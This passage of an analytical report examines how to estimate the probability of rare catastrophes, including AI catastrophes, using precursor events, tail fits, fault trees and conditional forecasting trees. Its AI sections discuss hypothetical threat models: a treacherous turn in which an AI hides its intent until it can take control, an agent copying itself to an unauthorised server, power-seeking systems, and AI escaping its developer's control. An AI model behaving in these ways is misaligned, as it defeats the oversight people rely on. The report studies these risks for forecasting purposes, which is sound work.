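The first such total covered 1969 to 1979. Contractors screened about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Purple (1982) named three major contributors to the estimate in *Board Notification*, an NRC memorandum to licensing boards: the accident at Three Mile Island, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California.

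The nuclear industry's safety institute replied that the estimate was thirty times too high, for reasons described in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983). The institute gave credit for repairs made after the accidents and for operators' ability to improvise. It also counted reactor-years up to 1982 but added no precursors from 1979 to 1982, which was bound to lower its estimate.

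Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, defended the list of the fifty or so most serious events but called the overall accident frequency the method's least reliable result. In this report's terms, he trusted the method's discrimination more than its calibration. An analyst relies more on calculation and less on observation with each step from a failed pump to a damaged core.

The NRC's current list allows a rough check of calibration. The ratings of the significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, excluding Three Mile Island, add up to about 1.0. Browns Ferry contributes 0.4, Rancho Seco 0.3, and 39 other events the remaining 0.3. The ratings therefore imply about one accident in that period, and there was one. This is encouraging, but exactly one accident could also have happened if the ratings were five times too low or ten times too high. The analysts also knew about Three Mile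 Island when they made the ratings.

That accident involved a loss of cooling water and a relief valve that stuck open. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC rates that event at 0.001, the lowest rating that gets an event onto the list. The rating may be right, since valves can stick open many times without destroying a reactor. But the case shows that a precursor can look unremarkable beside the accident it resembles.

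The opposite mistake is to treat an accident as inevitable once it has happened. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the valve at Three Mile Island could have closed, so giving the accident a rating of 1 in the total counts it too heavily. They also cite a finding that the NRC's plant models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. A list of real events at least exposes this weakness in reactor risk models.

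Precursors also change the risk they are used to estimate. Purple expected later modifications to remove about 85% of the risk in the first estimate, and Wheatley and colleagues find that the estimated accident rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. An analyst who applied the 1970s total to the 1990s would have been badly wrong, even if every rating had been correct when she made it.

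### Reading the tail from smaller events

The other approach fits a curve to the sizes of past events and extends it to sizes that are rare or have never occurred, so it needs no judgment about individual near misses. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses this approach to examine whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next largest event in the data.

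The data covered 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attacks and drew thousands of random samples from the rest to see how much the estimate depended on which attacks happened to occur. For each sample, they chose a death toll above which a simple curve matched the data well, fitted the curve to the attacks above it, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11. They then averaged these chances to get the final probability.

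One of the curves was a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least x people falls in proportion to x^−(α−1). Among attacks with ten or more deaths, α was about 2.4, give or take 0.1. An attack with at least 3,000 deaths is then about 300^−1.4 as common as one with at least ten, or roughly one in 2,900. If there were 1,000 attacks with ten or more deaths, the chance that at least one would reach 3,000 would be about 29%. A small error in α changes this estimate a lot, since the chance would be 17% if α were 2.5 and 45% if it were 2.3.

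The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. Two other shapes, which decline differently for the largest attacks, fitted the data about as well as the power law, and a statistical test could not distinguish among them. Across their models, Clauset and Woodard put the probability of at least one attack of September 11's size in the 40 years at 11–35%. So September 11 was not a statistical outlier, but the wide range reflects how little the smaller attacks reveal about the probability of one that large. They also tested the method on artificial data, and with samples of 100 or more events, its estimates were within a few percent of the true probability on average. But the artificial data followed a power law, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when the real tail has another shape.

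Paddock's (2013) *Editorial*, published with the study, reports that other statisticians questioned how best to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent and alike, as the method assumes. Clauset and Woodard say their view of terrorism, in which a single worldwide process produces every attack, is uncommon.

Estimates vary widely even for physical hazards. Samotsvety's forecasters collected estimates of the chance, per decade, of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, the usual benchmark for extreme storms. Fitting a curve to recent measurements gives 0.7%. Using only the time since 1859 gives 4.1% or 11.3%, depending on the formula, and reconstructions of older storms give 6.4%. The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest, though the process presumably works much the same way every century.

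### The accident triangle and Texas City

Both methods assume that small events and large ones are related. The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man who wrote in 1931 that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that the layers had the same causes and that reducing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

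The standard counterexample is the March 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, and a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury figures for evidence that its processes were safe. Injury figures mostly reflect accidents such as falls and strained backs, and a refinery can prevent all of those without checking whether the level gauge on a tower works.

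Federal investigators found eight serious releases of flammable vapour from the same stack between 1994 and 2004. The refinery's managers could have learned a good deal from those warnings, so Texas City is an argument for choosing the right small events to count. The NRC counts only failures that lie on a path to core damage, which excludes injuries such as a worker's broken ankle.

Statistical studies of the triangle have had mixed results. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from more than 25,000 workplaces. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, a summary for mining safety managers, the researchers explain that their result depended on how they defined severity. When they used working days lost, the link with deaths weakened steadily as injuries became less severe, as the triangle predicts. This pattern disappeared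 when they used the mining regulator's fixed categories. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a study of construction injuries, describes strong evidence that the ratio of minor to severe injuries isn't fixed, and a newer hypothesis that deaths and serious injuries happen for different reasons.

### Counting AI incidents

Public incident databases are a starting point for applying these methods to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports what 22 experts at a workshop thought of such data. Developers publicise successes more readily than failures. Reports often establish that something went wrong but omit which tools or abilities the AI system used, and it is hard to divide blame for the harm between the AI and the people using it. Lists of software vulnerabilities usually leave out AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm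 it. Estimates of damage also vary so much between sources that it is difficult to check a risk model against past incidents.

Uneven reporting makes the total too small and can also change the slope of the curve. Suppose newspapers report every AI accident with 100 deaths but only one in ten of those with a single death, and the share rises smoothly in between. Large accidents then look too common relative to small ones. If an analyst fits a power law to the reported accidents and extends it from 100 deaths to a million, she will overestimate the frequency of million-death accidents by a factor of about 100. If failures at the top of the range were hidden instead, her estimate would be too low.

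Nuclear operators have a legal duty to report failures, but similar duties for AI developers are recent. Jackson and colleagues mention New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Better reporting would improve the count of precursors, but it wouldn't establish how likely each one was to lead to catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a server it had no permission to use, and engineers notice within an hour. A pessimist might put the chance that this could have ended in catastrophe at one in 1,000, and an optimist at one in ten million. The NRC's models list the safeguards that would have to fail next in a reactor, but there is no agreed model of this kind for AI. If the pessimist and the optimist rate a hundred such incidents the same way and add up their estimates, the totals will still differ by a factor of 10,000.

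AI also changes faster than reactors do, so a record of chatbots giving bad advice is weak evidence about systems that can work unattended for days. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, their median forecast for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If they are right, incidents recorded under slow progress could understate the risk under rapid progress by a factor of about twelve.

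### Thresholds between an incident and a catastrophe

Forecasters can also be asked about harms of intermediate size, which are more likely to occur while the forecast still matters.

| What AI causes | Whose forecast | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts | 2050 | 62% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Metaculus, as quoted by Samotsvety in 2024 | 2032 | 25% |
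| More than a million deaths in one year | Samotsvety | Within ten years of 2024 | 10% (range 1–40%) |
| Deaths of more than a tenth of humanity | LEAP experts | 2050 | 2% |

LEAP's question about 50 deaths could resolve fairly soon. The experts put half of their 62% probability on the event happening by 2035, which gives about a 31% chance of an answer by then. Superforecasters gave the event a 70% chance by 2050 and the public gave it 35%, so if it happened, that would favour the superforecasters over the public by 2 to 1.

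Smaller accidents would reveal less about the forecast of 2%. In Clauset and Woodard's power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a terrorist attack about 25 times rarer. In the LEAP forecasts, going from 50 deaths to 800 million, a sixteen-million-fold increase, lowers the probability only from 62% to 2%. That is a factor of 31, or less than a factor of two for each tenfold increase, and it is even smaller if some of the 62% comes from financial losses without deaths. A curve like the one for terrorism would give a probability far below 2%. Either the experts think AI accidents have an extraordinarily heavy tail, or they expect the largest catastrophe to have different causes from smaller accidents. The second seems more likely, because they most often expected the smaller harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which are not the usual explanations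 of how AI might kill a tenth of humanity.

Samotsvety's threshold of a million deaths is closer to the catastrophe, but it can be hard to attribute those deaths to a single cause. A war fought with AI weapons would count under both "war" and "AI", and one forecaster was unsure whether a war caused by AI should count as an AI catastrophe. The individual forecasts ranged from 1% to 40%, and some of that spread may reflect different interpretations of the question. A question meant to test forecasters needs a rule, set in advance, for classifying such cases.

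### Catastrophes with smaller versions, and without

Some AI catastrophes have obvious smaller versions. An attack that shuts down a continent's electricity would probably follow attacks on single companies or cities that used similar tools against similar defences. Errors by AI systems that control infrastructure should also vary in severity. Military systems may cause false alarms and skirmishes before they cause a large war. Armed forces could rate these incidents much as the NRC rates a stuck valve, if they were willing to share the details.

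Smaller events are harder to use as stand-ins for an AI-assisted biological attack. Failed attempts and seizures of materials would be informative precursors, but a pathogen either dies out or spreads, so there may be few outbreaks of intermediate size from which to estimate the probability of a very large one.

The catastrophe with the least warning is one in which a capable AI system deliberately behaves well until it can take control, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Before the event, the system's record would look the same as a safe system's. Weaker or less patient systems might try too early and fail, and those failures would be excellent precursors. Whether they happen first depends on whether AI systems become able to attempt a takeover before they can recognise that an attempt is hopeless, and we can't tell that from incident counts. A gradual loss of human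 control might also leave no warning in an incident database, because people could take each step willingly.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, with 6 percentage points from kinds of catastrophe that usually give warning and 4 from kinds that don't. If a catastrophe of the first kind is coming, she thinks there is an 80% chance of an incident with at least 50 deaths by 2035. Otherwise, she gives such an incident a 30% chance, for unrelated reasons. If 2035 arrives without one, the 6 points should fall to about 1.8 and the 4 points should hardly change, leaving a total of about 6%. If an incident does happen, her total should rise to about 18%, unless people respond with new protections, as they did after Three Mile Island. Some LEAP forecasters expect smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before a larger one can occur.

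## Does breaking the event into steps give parts that can be checked?

The NRC rates near misses with a computer model that splits a reactor accident into steps. Forecasters can decompose other catastrophes in the same way, by splitting them into steps or causes, judging each one, and combining the results. Decomposition is attractive for rare events because the steps may be common even if the catastrophe has never happened, so forecasters can check some of their judgments against outcomes.

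### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to break an event into steps. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard, which may work or fail. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If several independent failures must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, she adds the probabilities to get an approximate total. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of both diagrams to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975.

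Suppose a warehouse has one fire every ten years, its alarm fails in one fire in 20, and its sprinklers fail in one in 50. If these failures are independent, both will fail in the same fire about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 per year). That is too rare to observe directly, but an inspector can test 1,000 alarms and 1,000 sprinklers in similar warehouses. If these estimates are right, she should find about 50 broken alarms and 20 broken sprinklers, which is enough to notice if either probability is wrong by a factor of two.

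Her tests do not show whether she was right to multiply the probabilities. If one fire in a hundred cuts the power to both the alarm and the sprinkler pump, they will fail together about ten times as often as she calculated. She could test every alarm and every sprinkler separately without discovering this.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of twelve failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled twelve of them at once.

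### How errors combine

If one analyst gives each of six steps a probability of 80% and another gives each 60%, their probabilities for the whole event are 26% and 4.7%, which differ by a factor of 5.6.

The size of the final error depends on whether the errors at each step share a cause. Suppose an analyst's number for each of six steps is too high or too low by a factor of 1.33, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. If the direction of each error is random, some errors will cancel out, and her total will typically be wrong by a factor of about two. If all six errors go in the same direction because she is generally too optimistic about safeguards, her total will be wrong by a factor of 5.6. Checking the steps helps most when it reveals such a habit, because she can then also correct her numbers for the steps that have no outcomes to check against.

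### The record of reactor models

Nuclear power provides the longest test of such calculations. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared the industry's history of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years with the most pessimistic of the usual model results, one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The models implied about one accident, but three to five had happened, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three. For large releases of radioactivity, the models implied 0.1, but two to four had happened.

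Luck could explain the first gap. If one accident is expected, three or more will happen about 8% of the time. The releases are harder to attribute to luck, because if 0.1 are expected, two or more will happen only about 0.5% of the time. Sornette and colleagues call both discrepancies worrying but warn against broad conclusions from such small numbers.

They also looked at 99 nuclear incidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage, and concluded that models had underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about a hundred. They admit that the database behind this figure is too unreliable to base policy on. They attribute the underestimate to the way damage spreads in cascades. When they fitted a simple cascade model to the old risk calculations, each level of damage had a 90% chance of leading to the next, while the real losses implied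 95%. That difference makes a cascade about 15 times as likely to pass through 50 levels.

Raju counts eight core-damage accidents up to the end of 2012, including three partial meltdowns at French and East German plants that Sornette and colleagues leave out. The makers of two new reactor designs claimed accident rates of five to seven in ten million reactor-years. At those rates, the whole industry should have had about 0.01 accidents over the same period. Raju concludes that the industry's figures are almost certainly wrong, even if safety has improved steadily. But the accidents happened in older reactors, so they are evidence against the method of calculation and only indirectly against the figures for the new designs.

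*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that specialists in reactor risk think it unfair to compare their models with accidents of every kind, because many of the models cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. This defends the method, but it also means that readers should not take the resulting number as the probability of an accident. A model that leaves out tsunamis can estimate pump failures correctly and still be useless for estimating the total risk at a coastal plant.

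The models may also have become more accurate. The precursor study by Wheatley and colleagues estimates a historical core damage rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, but a rate below 1 per 10,000 for recent American reactors, which agrees with current risk models. This agreement is weaker evidence of the models' accuracy than it seems, because the study's conditional probabilities come largely from the same kind of model.

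Engineers have better evidence that the models help them find weak points. Proske, in *Safety Targets for Probabilistic Safety Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plants*, rejects the claim that the method has proved very limited. He describes the Swiss plant at Beznau, where the first full analysis, in 1983, estimated a high accident frequency. The operators then strengthened cable trays and masonry walls, added a backup power supply and wrote new emergency procedures.

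### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

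NASA later re-estimated the risk using the Shuttle's risk model and what analysts had learned from 30 years of operation, according to its summary of *Shuttle Risk Progression*. A collectSPACE news report gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. If that is right, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of 10,000.

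The flight record supports only part of this. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. That sequence is nearly 800 times as likely at the engineers' odds, a constant 1 in 100, as at the managers' odds. But it is only about 1.1 times as likely at the engineers' odds as at the reconstructed ones, too small a difference to tell those two apart. The evidence for 1 in 10 comes from breaking the event into steps with hindsight, since analysts in 2010 knew about weaknesses in the early Shuttles that nobody had listed in 1981.

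Other rockets show the same pattern. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than risk models predicted. The models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many early faults. This is a bad sign for models of AI risk, because developers replace AI systems so often that most never reach maturity.

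### How the layout of a tree changes the numbers

Someone must also decide which branches to draw, and this affects the answers. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often different problems would keep a car from starting. One group saw a tree with six named causes and a branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees that left out three of the named causes. These two groups should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems".

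| Tree | Missing causes | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | | 7.8% |
| Shortened | Starter, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Shortened | Battery, fuel, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

In one study, people who saw a fault tree with some causes removed should have moved the probability of those causes to the branch labelled "other". They moved only a small part of it and gave most of the rest to the causes still shown. Experienced car mechanics were insensitive to the omissions too. The study also found that a cause seemed more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches. An expert who reviews a fault tree for a new technology is therefore unlikely to notice how much it omits, and the "other" branch will probably be too small.

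*Support Theory* (Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, 1994) proposes that people's estimates depend on how an event is described, because a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. In one experiment, students put the share of American deaths due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate estimates added up to 53%, so the separate estimates for all deaths came to 126%.

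Even the number of categories affects people's estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people who judge an unfamiliar set of possibilities lean toward giving each the same probability. Someone who divides the risk from AI equally between "misuse" and "loss of control" gives loss of control 50%. If she splits misuse into cyberattacks, biological weapons and war, and again divides the risk equally, loss of control falls to 25%, although she has learned nothing new about it.

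In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, each of 18 AI risks was given a more than 10% chance of happening by 2030. The chance of at least one happening would be above 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate, if they overlapped completely. Combining such estimates requires knowing how much the risks overlap, which can't be worked out from the separate estimates.

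Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported a finding in 2023 that seems to contradict all this. People judged an outcome less likely when they saw the probability of every route to it, which Karmarkar and Kupor called the unlikelihood effect. In one of their 13 experiments, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of an infection from a flea bite. Some were told that one kind of flea was responsible, and others were shown seven kinds whose probabilities averaged about 8%. Those shown seven kinds rated the infection as less likely.

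*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) re-analysed the data and found that most people with the longer list answered close to 58%. A small group gave very low answers, which accounted for much of the difference. In a new experiment, people who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect, while those who did not showed a large one. Some people had averaged the seven numbers instead of adding them.

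Helping people with the arithmetic reduced the effect. Without help, the list lowered ratings by 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart cut this to 0.23, and a practice sum about car owners removed it. In another scenario, about an allergy to two kinds of pollen, practice only reduced the effect from 0.85 to 0.37. Ingendahl and colleagues therefore conclude that the effect is real, but that much of it comes from people misreading the numbers.

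These findings are consistent because filling in a tree is a different task from reading one. Tversky and Koehler's students had to estimate the probabilities themselves, and their estimates rose as they thought of more causes. Readers in the flea experiments were given the numbers, and some combined them wrongly. A fault tree for AI could therefore raise its maker's estimate of the risk but leave a hurried minister who reads it with a lower one.

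### Listing and chaining

Listing causes also tends to raise an estimate because few people are willing to write down a probability below 1%. Ten independent causes at 1% each give a total of nearly 10%, even if each is really much less likely than that. A chain of steps tends to lower the estimate, because few people are willing to write 99%. If nobody goes above 90% for any step, the estimate for a chain of six can't exceed about 53%, even if the event is almost certain.

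The same person could therefore reach a high figure for an event by listing the ways it could happen, or a low one by listing the conditions that must all hold for it to happen. Both formats would give the same figure if all the probabilities were accurate and she allowed correctly for overlaps and dependence.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Trees can produce extremely small probabilities, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we shouldn't take these at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

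P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

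The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Few of those errors would have changed a conclusion. The retraction estimate, however, leaves out serious flaws that don't lead to a retraction.

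The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. Suppose one calculation puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% and another puts it at 20%. Each has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The first estimate rises to about 0.8%, and the second falls to 18.5%. People who calculate a very low risk from AI therefore need more confidence in their model than people who calculate a high one.

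The 5% is hard to estimate because it is the probability of the catastrophe if we set the argument aside, which for AI is what the original dispute was about. We also shouldn't apply the correction twice. A forecaster who raised her estimate because her reasons might be wrong has already made it, and the LEAP experts' 0.3% may include such doubts.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the best-known decomposition of AI risk into a series of premises. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

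| By 2070 | Probability | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Benchmarks and performance at real work |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Investment, sales and use |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that do | 40% | Experiments, so far on weaker systems |
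| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | A public event |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Nothing until it happens |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing, since it is partly a judgment of value |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Small changes at every step would have a large effect on the total. If we halve Carlsmith's doubt about each premise, so that 65% becomes 82.5% and 40% becomes 70%, the total rises from 5% to 29%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the report and put the total above 77%. Six equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 96% to give a total of 77%, compared with 61% to give Carlsmith's 5%.

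Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. His example was a 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. The error Yudkowsky describes is real, although a single case chosen after the outcome was known proves little.

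Multiplying the chances of each step can give too low an estimate when people forget that passing one stage is evidence about the next. Suppose an analyst thinks a candidate facing six stages is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 30% chance. The candidate's chance at the first stage is 60%. If he passes, he is probably strong, so his chance at the second is 75%. With each further pass it rises to 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which makes his chance of passing all six about 27%. An analyst who uses 60% for every stage gets 4.7%.

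The same could be true of AI. If researchers find that making AI systems safe is much harder than expected, that may also be a reason to expect them to be bad at containing a system that misbehaves. People who use Carlsmith's structure have to raise their probabilities for the later steps to allow for this, and they may not raise them enough.

Carlsmith's defenders can answer that his probabilities are explicitly conditional, so multiplying them is correct. Carlsmith also warned in his report that a long chain of premises might push the total too low, and suggested restating the argument with fewer premises as a check. Calling the reasoning a fallacy also doesn't show which number is wrong. Some events require six unlikely things to happen, so their estimated probability should be low.

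In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares reversed this structure by arguing that a good outcome requires several things to go right, including the state of the world, the technical work and the conduct of the organisations that build the AI. If three such conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of a good outcome is 12.5%. A reluctance to assign extreme probabilities to the conditions then raises the estimate of disaster instead of lowering it.

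Soares's layout rests on the premise that disaster follows if any condition fails, which makes catastrophe the default, whereas in Carlsmith's the default is safety. They disagree mainly about which default is right, so better estimates of the individual steps would not settle the dispute.

### Risk models built from benchmarks

More recent models are designed to connect at least some steps to measurements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed mainly for cyberattacks. It includes estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself broken into steps, such as getting into a network.

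To allow for AI, they choose a benchmark whose tasks resemble a step and rank the tasks by difficulty. They ask experts how likely the step would be if a particular task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. Experts answer for about five tasks, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer draws thousands of random values from the resulting ranges and combines them into a distribution of yearly damage.

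When a new AI system appears, anyone can measure its benchmark score and use it to update the risk estimate. Only the score is observed, though. Experts estimate how it relates to success in a real attack, and any error they share carries through to the total. Nobody can check these estimates the way researchers did in the *Scalable Delphi* experiment, because they concern attacks outside the benchmark.

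Murray and colleagues ran one small test of the process. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This shows that he read carefully and could spot certain false numbers, but not that the other nine were right. An expert might reject a false 90% and still be unable to tell 5% from 1%.

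Murray and colleagues' discussion of how finely to divide a risk is more useful. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, but each division can leave out routes that an expert would have included in a broader judgment. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they judge different steps, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when they have data on a broad step but not on its parts.

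Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. A network can include the shared causes that a simple chain leaves out, but it requires more numbers. A step that depends on three earlier yes-or-no events needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of outcomes. They also point out that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a pump.

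Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, broke down the risk of a single person or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. The six parameters in his model cover how many people have suitable backgrounds, how many of them have the skill, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He estimated the current probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He estimated that this would rise to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI gave another 10% of science and engineering graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helped with planning.

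Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% at present and 0.6% with such AI. They were responding to a model that Righetti had already built, so despite the apparently good agreement, they may have shared its omissions, like the mechanics who reviewed a shortened fault tree.

Researchers can check some of Righetti's parameters. Population statistics give the number of graduates, and a randomised trial can measure how much AI improves their laboratory skills, but neither gives the number of people who would try. Righetti assumes that about one attempt in five would lead to an epidemic, so his estimated risk of 0.15% a year implies roughly one attempt every 130 years. Even if trials measured AI's effect on skill exactly, doubling the guess about how many people would try would double the estimated risk.

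## Can conditional trees test a forecast before the catastrophe?

Nobody can check the final premises in Carlsmith's argument until the catastrophe happens. A conditional tree links the catastrophe to earlier events whose outcomes will be known within a few years. The forecaster estimates how likely each earlier event is, and how likely the catastrophe would be if that event did or didn't happen. A tester can score her forecasts of the earlier events and check whether she then revises her forecast of the catastrophe as she said she would.

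### How a tree works

Call the catastrophe U and the nearer event C. A forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

P(U) = P(U | C) P(C) + P(U | not C) P(not C)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 10% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will run outside its developer's control for a month. If that escape happened, she would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 5%. This branch contributes 0.1 × 5% = 0.5 percentage points of her 1%. The other 0.5 points must come from the 90% of cases without an escape, so her estimate there has to be 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56%. If she says her estimate would stay at 1% without an escape, her total becomes 0.5% + 0.9% = 1.4%, which contradicts her original 1%.

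The formula also limits how much a likely event can raise her estimate. Her estimate after C can't exceed P(U)/P(C), which is 10% here. Someone who puts the catastrophe at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise her estimate to 1%.

A tree can have several layers, such as one for an event by 2030 and another for an event by 2050. Each extra yes-or-no event doubles the number of branches, so with four events a forecaster has to estimate the probability of the catastrophe sixteen times.

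### Value of information

A nearer event is useful if its outcome is uncertain and would change the forecaster's estimate. The value of information combines both conditions in one number, the improvement she expects in her logarithmic score on the catastrophe from learning whether C happened. If her estimate moves from p to q, the expected improvement is

D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

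and the value of information is the average of this over the two answers, weighted by P(C) and P(not C).

The question about the escaped AI system has a value of 0.0052. The most this forecaster could gain from any question is 0.056, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, so the escape question provides about 9% of the maximum. The table compares it with two other invented events for the same forecaster.

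| Event | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system escapes for a month | 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9% |
| AI system seizes a country's weapons | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 3% |
| AI company doubles its revenue | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The second event would alarm her most, but she hardly expects it to happen. She would learn little from whether the third happens, which has about an even chance.

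All these values come from the forecaster's own probabilities, so a forecaster with foolish beliefs about what escaped AI systems would do could still find the first question extremely informative. The measure shows which questions matter to her forecast, but not whether that forecast is right.

### Finding better questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and asked which events would change their estimates. Question writers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers then chose some for them to spend about 20 minutes each on. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites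 Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). The best interview question was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people in some country out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs, or restrict their movement. It was worth 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

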